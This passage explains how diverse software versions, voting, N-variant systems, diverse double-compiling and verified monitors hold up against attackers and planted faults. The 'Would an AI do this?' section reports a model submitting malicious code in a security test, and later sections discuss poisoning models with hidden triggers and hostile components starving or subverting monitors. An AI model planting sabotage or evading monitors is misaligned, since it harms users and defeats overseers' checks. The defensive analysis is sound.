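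One of the AI-written launch interceptor programs failed on 419 of a million random inputs. An attacker who tries random inputs on a copy of the program would need about 2,400 tries on average to find one that makes it fail, and could then reuse that input repeatedly. Even if the program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) were one in a billion, the search would take only about 17 minutes on average at a million tries a second. An attacker who can read the code may not need to search.

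Voting also helps less against an attacker who searches for inputs that cause failures, because the attacker needs only one input that defeats the vote, however rare such inputs are. In the launch interceptor experiment with coding agents, a majority vote of three cut the average failure rate threefold. But it reduced the share of systems that failed on at least one of the million inputs only from 44% (21 of the 48 single programs) to 32% (5,452 of the 17,296 possible sets of three). An attacker who knew those inputs could make any of these systems fail.

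A planted fault can be far harder to find by testing. Suppose a payment program makes all the right checks, except that its author has added a condition approving any transfer whose 64-bit reference number has one particular value. There are 2⁶⁴ possible numbers, so the chance that a billion random tests include the right one is about

10⁹ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹

or 5 in 100 billion. At a million tests a second, testers would need about 400,000 years for an even chance of finding it.

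After a billion random tests without a failure, a tester can still correctly claim, by the usual rule for failure-free tests, 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than 3 in a billion random payments, but the attacker's payment will not be random. An assessor who put the chance of a planted trigger at 1% before testing should still put it at 1% afterwards, because a program with the trigger would almost certainly have passed too. Reading the code, or using a tool that lists the branches the tests never reached, is much more likely to find it.

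The difficulty function does not help either, because the task does not make that reference number hard to handle. The program fails on it only because the author chose it.

| Statement | Demands arrive by chance | An attacker searches for demands | An author has planted a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-free random tests limit the failure rate in use | Yes, if the tests resemble use | No | No |
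| The difficulty function predicts how often versions fail together | Yes | No, though it can show which demands are worth trying | No |
| A trusted voter gives the right output if most versions do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A valid proof covers every input | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Would an AI do this?

Planted faults once required a dishonest programmer or an intruder, but an AI model may now introduce one without being asked. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI (2026) reported in October that this caused no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 100 similar simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6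 Astra and between 0 and 8% for six other models.

These percentages do not measure how often models plant faults in ordinary programming work. The tasks were hacking challenges, the researchers had switched off some safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results were fabricated. The newer Claude models attacked much less often, but they also suspected more often that somebody was testing them, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and found no confirmed sabotage. Deliberate faults are therefore a realistic possibility in AI-written code, but nobody can yet give a useful estimate of how likely they are.

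### Counting authors

A designer who can't put a number on the risk can still work out how many hostile authors a vote would withstand. With a trusted voter and three versions, a single hostile author loses because the other two versions agree on the right output, but two hostile authors who have agreed on a trigger win. In general, if there are N versions and the voter needs k of them to agree, k hostile authors can push a wrong output through and N − k + 1 can block the right one.

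| Versions that must agree | Hostile authors needed to pass a wrong output | Hostile authors needed to block the right output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

Requiring all three versions to agree gives the best protection against a wrong output, but it lets any one author stop the system. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same trade-off for decisions about whom to trust. They note that voting is fairly rare in security and works only if a majority of the voters is unlikely to be compromised.

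The table assumes that the honest versions are right when the trigger arrives. An attacker who has planted a fault in one version and found an accidental fault in another may control two votes out of three. In the worst case, the hostile version gives the same wrong answer as an honest one whenever that one fails. If the two honest versions each have a pfd of 0.001 and fail independently, the majority is wrong on about 2 demands in a thousand, compared with about 3 in a million if all three versions were honest.

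The table also assumes that a version can affect the result only through its vote. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attacker may break into one server of a redundant group and use it to subvert the others. The owner then has more servers to defend and no extra protection. Versions that all write to the same database may have this weakness.

If one AI model writes all three versions of a program, anyone who can make that model misbehave controls the vote among them. Separate sessions keep agents from copying one another's shortcuts, but the agents still share a model and a specification. Suppose someone has trained the model to plant a certain fault in response to 1% of specifications, such as those that mention a particular company. All three versions would then contain the fault for 1 specification in 100, and voting would give no protection against it. If the versions instead came from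 three different models, each planting a fault in response to 1% of specifications independently of the others, at least two versions would contain a planted fault for about 3 specifications in 10,000.

Models from three companies may not count as three authors either, because they may have learned from the same public web pages and code. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on data that included malicious documents. The number of documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour hardly changed, although the largest training set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. An attacker therefore does not need to control a fixed percentage of the data, and one set of poisoned pages could reach several companies' models. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, small by current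 standards, so this is weaker evidence about the models that write most code today.

If all three versions pass through the same compiler or build server, whoever controls it can change all three. A project that lists what each version depends on should therefore also list every party able to alter that version, including the model's developer and the suppliers of libraries and tools. If any party is on two of the three lists, that party alone, if hostile, may be able to defeat a majority vote.

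### Choosing differences to suit the threat

In most projects that use diversity, developers hope their versions have different weaknesses. In what Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity, designers know which threats each part handles well and choose the parts to complement one another.

Their example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack on a network. The pair misses an attack only if both detectors miss it, so Littlewood and Miller's formula applies, with θ(x) now the chance that a detector misses attack x.

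Suppose every attack is either on a password or through faulty software. Detector A misses 1% of password attacks and 50% of software attacks, while detector B misses 50% of password attacks and 1% of software attacks. If their misses are independent within each type, A and B together miss 0.5% of each type. Two detectors with A's miss rates would together miss 0.01% of password attacks but 25% of software attacks.

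If both types are equally common, A and B each miss 25.5% of attacks on average, so a buyer who saw only the averages could not tell that they complement each other. The averages are also unreliable because attackers decide how common each type is. Attackers facing two detectors like A would stop attacking passwords, but changing the mix gains them nothing against A and B. A pair never misses more than its better detector does, even if misses within a type are not independent, so A and B together miss at most 1% of either type. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack.

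### Variants that one input cannot compromise

For some kinds of attack, designers can rule out a shared weakness. *N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, described such a design in 2006. One of the colleagues was John Knight, whose earlier experiment with Leveson had shown how often separately written programs fail together. The team used a tool to make slightly different variants of a single program instead of commissioning separate programs.

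In one arrangement, every memory address in the first variant starts with a 0 and every address in the second starts with a 1. A component called the polygrapher copies each input to both variants, and a monitor compares what they do. The variants behave identically on ordinary inputs. Many attacks trick a program into reading or writing at a particular memory address, which the attacker includes in the input. Both variants receive that address, and it must start with either 0 or 1, so it is invalid in one of them. That variant crashes, and the monitor stops the other before any output leaves the system.

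The argument rests on two properties:

- *Normal equivalence* means that the variants stay in matching states as long as nobody has compromised them.
- *Detection* means that any input of the stated kind that compromises one variant makes another raise an alarm.

Neither property depends on a secret. An attacker who knows exactly how the two variants differ still cannot write an address that starts with both 0 and 1. Other defences arrange a program's memory at random to hide where things are, and attackers have defeated some of them by working out the locations.

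Cox and colleagues also built variants that resist injected code, which is instructions an attacker inserts into a running program. They put a tag before every instruction, using 10101010 in one variant and 01010101 in the other. The system checks and removes the tags just before the instructions run. Injected instructions cannot carry the right tag for both variants, so at least one variant stops.

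They considered running the variants on two different types of processor instead, since most malicious code for one type would be invalid on the other. But some code can run on both. In 1984 two programmers won a contest with a string of bytes that was valid machine code on two different types of computer and did something different on each.

The guarantee covers only the stated kind of attack. Separating the addresses does not stop an attack that uses a position relative to existing data, such as "the next 20 bytes", because that position can be valid in both variants. An attacker who can change part of an existing address without changing its first digit may also succeed. The guarantee also depends on trusting the polygrapher, the monitor, the tool that makes the variants, and the parts of the operating system that the variants share.

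The monitor's effectiveness also depends on how closely it compares the variants. The first prototype compared only the replies two web servers sent over the network, so an attack could corrupt a server's data unnoticed. A harmless difference, such as the time printed on a page, could also raise a false alarm. The next prototype ran both variants on one machine and compared every request they made to the operating system, which removed most of these problems.

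*Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, later extended the method to attacks that corrupt data. For example, one variant can store a user's ID number normally while the other stores it with every bit flipped. If an attacker overwrites both with the same value, that value refers to a different user in each variant, and the monitor can detect the mismatch.

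Cox and colleagues count it as a success if an attack that would have stolen or altered data only shuts the service down. But restarting the service may not be enough. *n-m-Variant Systems*, a later paper on web applications, warns that a compromised server may already have changed the stored data, and that this data can compromise the server again after it restarts.

N-variant systems protect a program with accidental faults against attackers who search for inputs that trigger them, but they do not stop a fault planted in the program's logic. Normal equivalence requires every variant to do what the original program does, so each would approve the payment with the attacker's reference number.

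### Checking a compiler with another compiler

A maliciously altered compiler can insert a fault that no reader of a program's source code will find. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made this attack famous in a 1984 lecture. The altered compiler adds a back door whenever it compiles a certain program, such as the one that checks passwords. It also adds the same alteration whenever it compiles a new copy of the compiler, so the back door remains even though the source code of both programs is clean. According to Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson tried this on a real victim, who never noticed.

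Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed a test that uses a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler A. Its owner has A's source code and believes that A is the result of compiling that source code with A itself. The test has three steps:

1. Compile A's source code with an unrelated compiler, T. This produces a new compiler, which should behave exactly as A's source code specifies. Its machine code will look different from A's, because T translates programs in its own way.
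2. Compile A's source code again, this time with the new compiler. If the new compiler follows the source code, it should produce exactly the machine code that an honest A would.
3. Compare the result with A, bit by bit.

If the two match, A's machine code corresponds to its source code. If A contains Thompson's alteration, the two differ, because the alteration is not in the source code and T does not add it. The attacker can pass the test only by also altering T, or the tools used to run it, to produce the same hidden code.

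T can be slow and produce inefficient programs, as long as it compiles A's source code correctly. The comparison is simpler than a vote between separately written programs, because the results should match exactly if no one has tampered with the compiler, so no one has to choose a tolerance. The comparison requires A to produce the same output every time it compiles the same source code. A mismatch may also have a cause other than tampering, and Wheeler notes that the method can reveal some ordinary compiler defects.

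Diverse double-compiling cannot show that the source code itself is harmless. If the author of the payment program writes the trigger into its source code, an uncompromised compiler will include it in the compiled program. The test does make reading the source code worthwhile, because the reader can then be confident that the machine runs what the source code describes.

### Why a verified fallback holds up better

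A verified fallback's guarantee covers every command that the untrusted part could send, so it holds regardless of how many authors are honest. In the car example, the monitor already allows for the most dangerous command, full acceleration until the next check. Because the monitor does not rely on the controller's past behavior, the guarantee still applies if a hostile controller behaves perfectly for years and then reacts to a trigger.

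Sha notes that the output in the sorting example would be right even if the untrusted sorter were a person. Sha also gives the example of an aircraft autopilot that is certified to the highest safety level but takes its steering commands from guidance software too complex to certify to that level.

The bound that Littlewood and Rushby derived for a system with a complex part A and a simple part B becomes weaker under attack. It multiplies A's probability of failure on demand by the probability that B is imperfect, which is valid only if B's faults have no influence on which demand comes next. An attacker who knows of a fault in B can look for a demand that defeats both parts, and the product is then no longer a valid bound. But if B is perfect, no demand defeats the system, so the chance that an attacker ever succeeds is still at most the probability that B is imperfect, leaving aside faults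 that the two parts share.

With a pfd of 0.001 for A and a 0.01 probability that B is imperfect, the original bound is 1 in 100,000 for each random demand. Under attack, the bound is 1 in 100 for the system's whole life. Better evidence for the proof of B improves this bound, and so does a more careful review of the property the proof covers, but further testing of A does not.

### What a hostile component can still do

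The stated property matters more when the untrusted component is hostile, because the component can be designed to cause harm that the property doesn't cover. An accidental fault would cause such harm only by chance. The car's monitor prevents a collision with the obstacle ahead, but the advanced controller could still brake suddenly in front of a lorry or drive the passengers to the wrong town. The payroll program could use the gap in its acceptance test to swap two employees' salaries every month. Designers can write additional properties or limit what the component can do. For example, a sorting program with no network connection cannot send the list to anybody, whatever its code contains.

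The monitor also becomes a target. It has to read commands from the untrusted part, so an adversary can try many inputs to exploit an accidental fault in how it reads them. A monitor that accepts two numbers within fixed limits is much easier to verify than one that has to interpret a long plan. The protection that Sha requires must also cover the monitor's settings and sensors. The advanced controller should not be able to recalibrate, redirect or switch off any sensor that the monitor uses, or to install updates to the monitor.

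Computing time needs similar protection. If the controller and the monitor share a processor, a controller that uses all of it can delay the monitor until it is too late to brake. The monitor and the fallback therefore need a reserved share of the processor, or a processor of their own. In the Black-Box Simplex design, a hostile planner could submit plans that take too long to check. The machine would stay safe, but it might never do its job.

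Even with these safeguards, a hostile component can force the system onto its fallback at any time. For the million-item list, a hostile sorting program could make every job take about 83 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. In a reactor where either protection system can order a shutdown, a hostile program in one of them could shut the plant down repeatedly. The proof of safety still holds, but the owner loses the benefit of the complex program.

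Limiting the number of handovers reduces the damage. Once the limit is reached, the monitor can leave the fallback in charge until somebody has investigated. The investigation may take days, so the fallback has to be good enough to run for that long. Driving slowly is enough for a delivery robot, but an aircraft's fallback has to be able to land.
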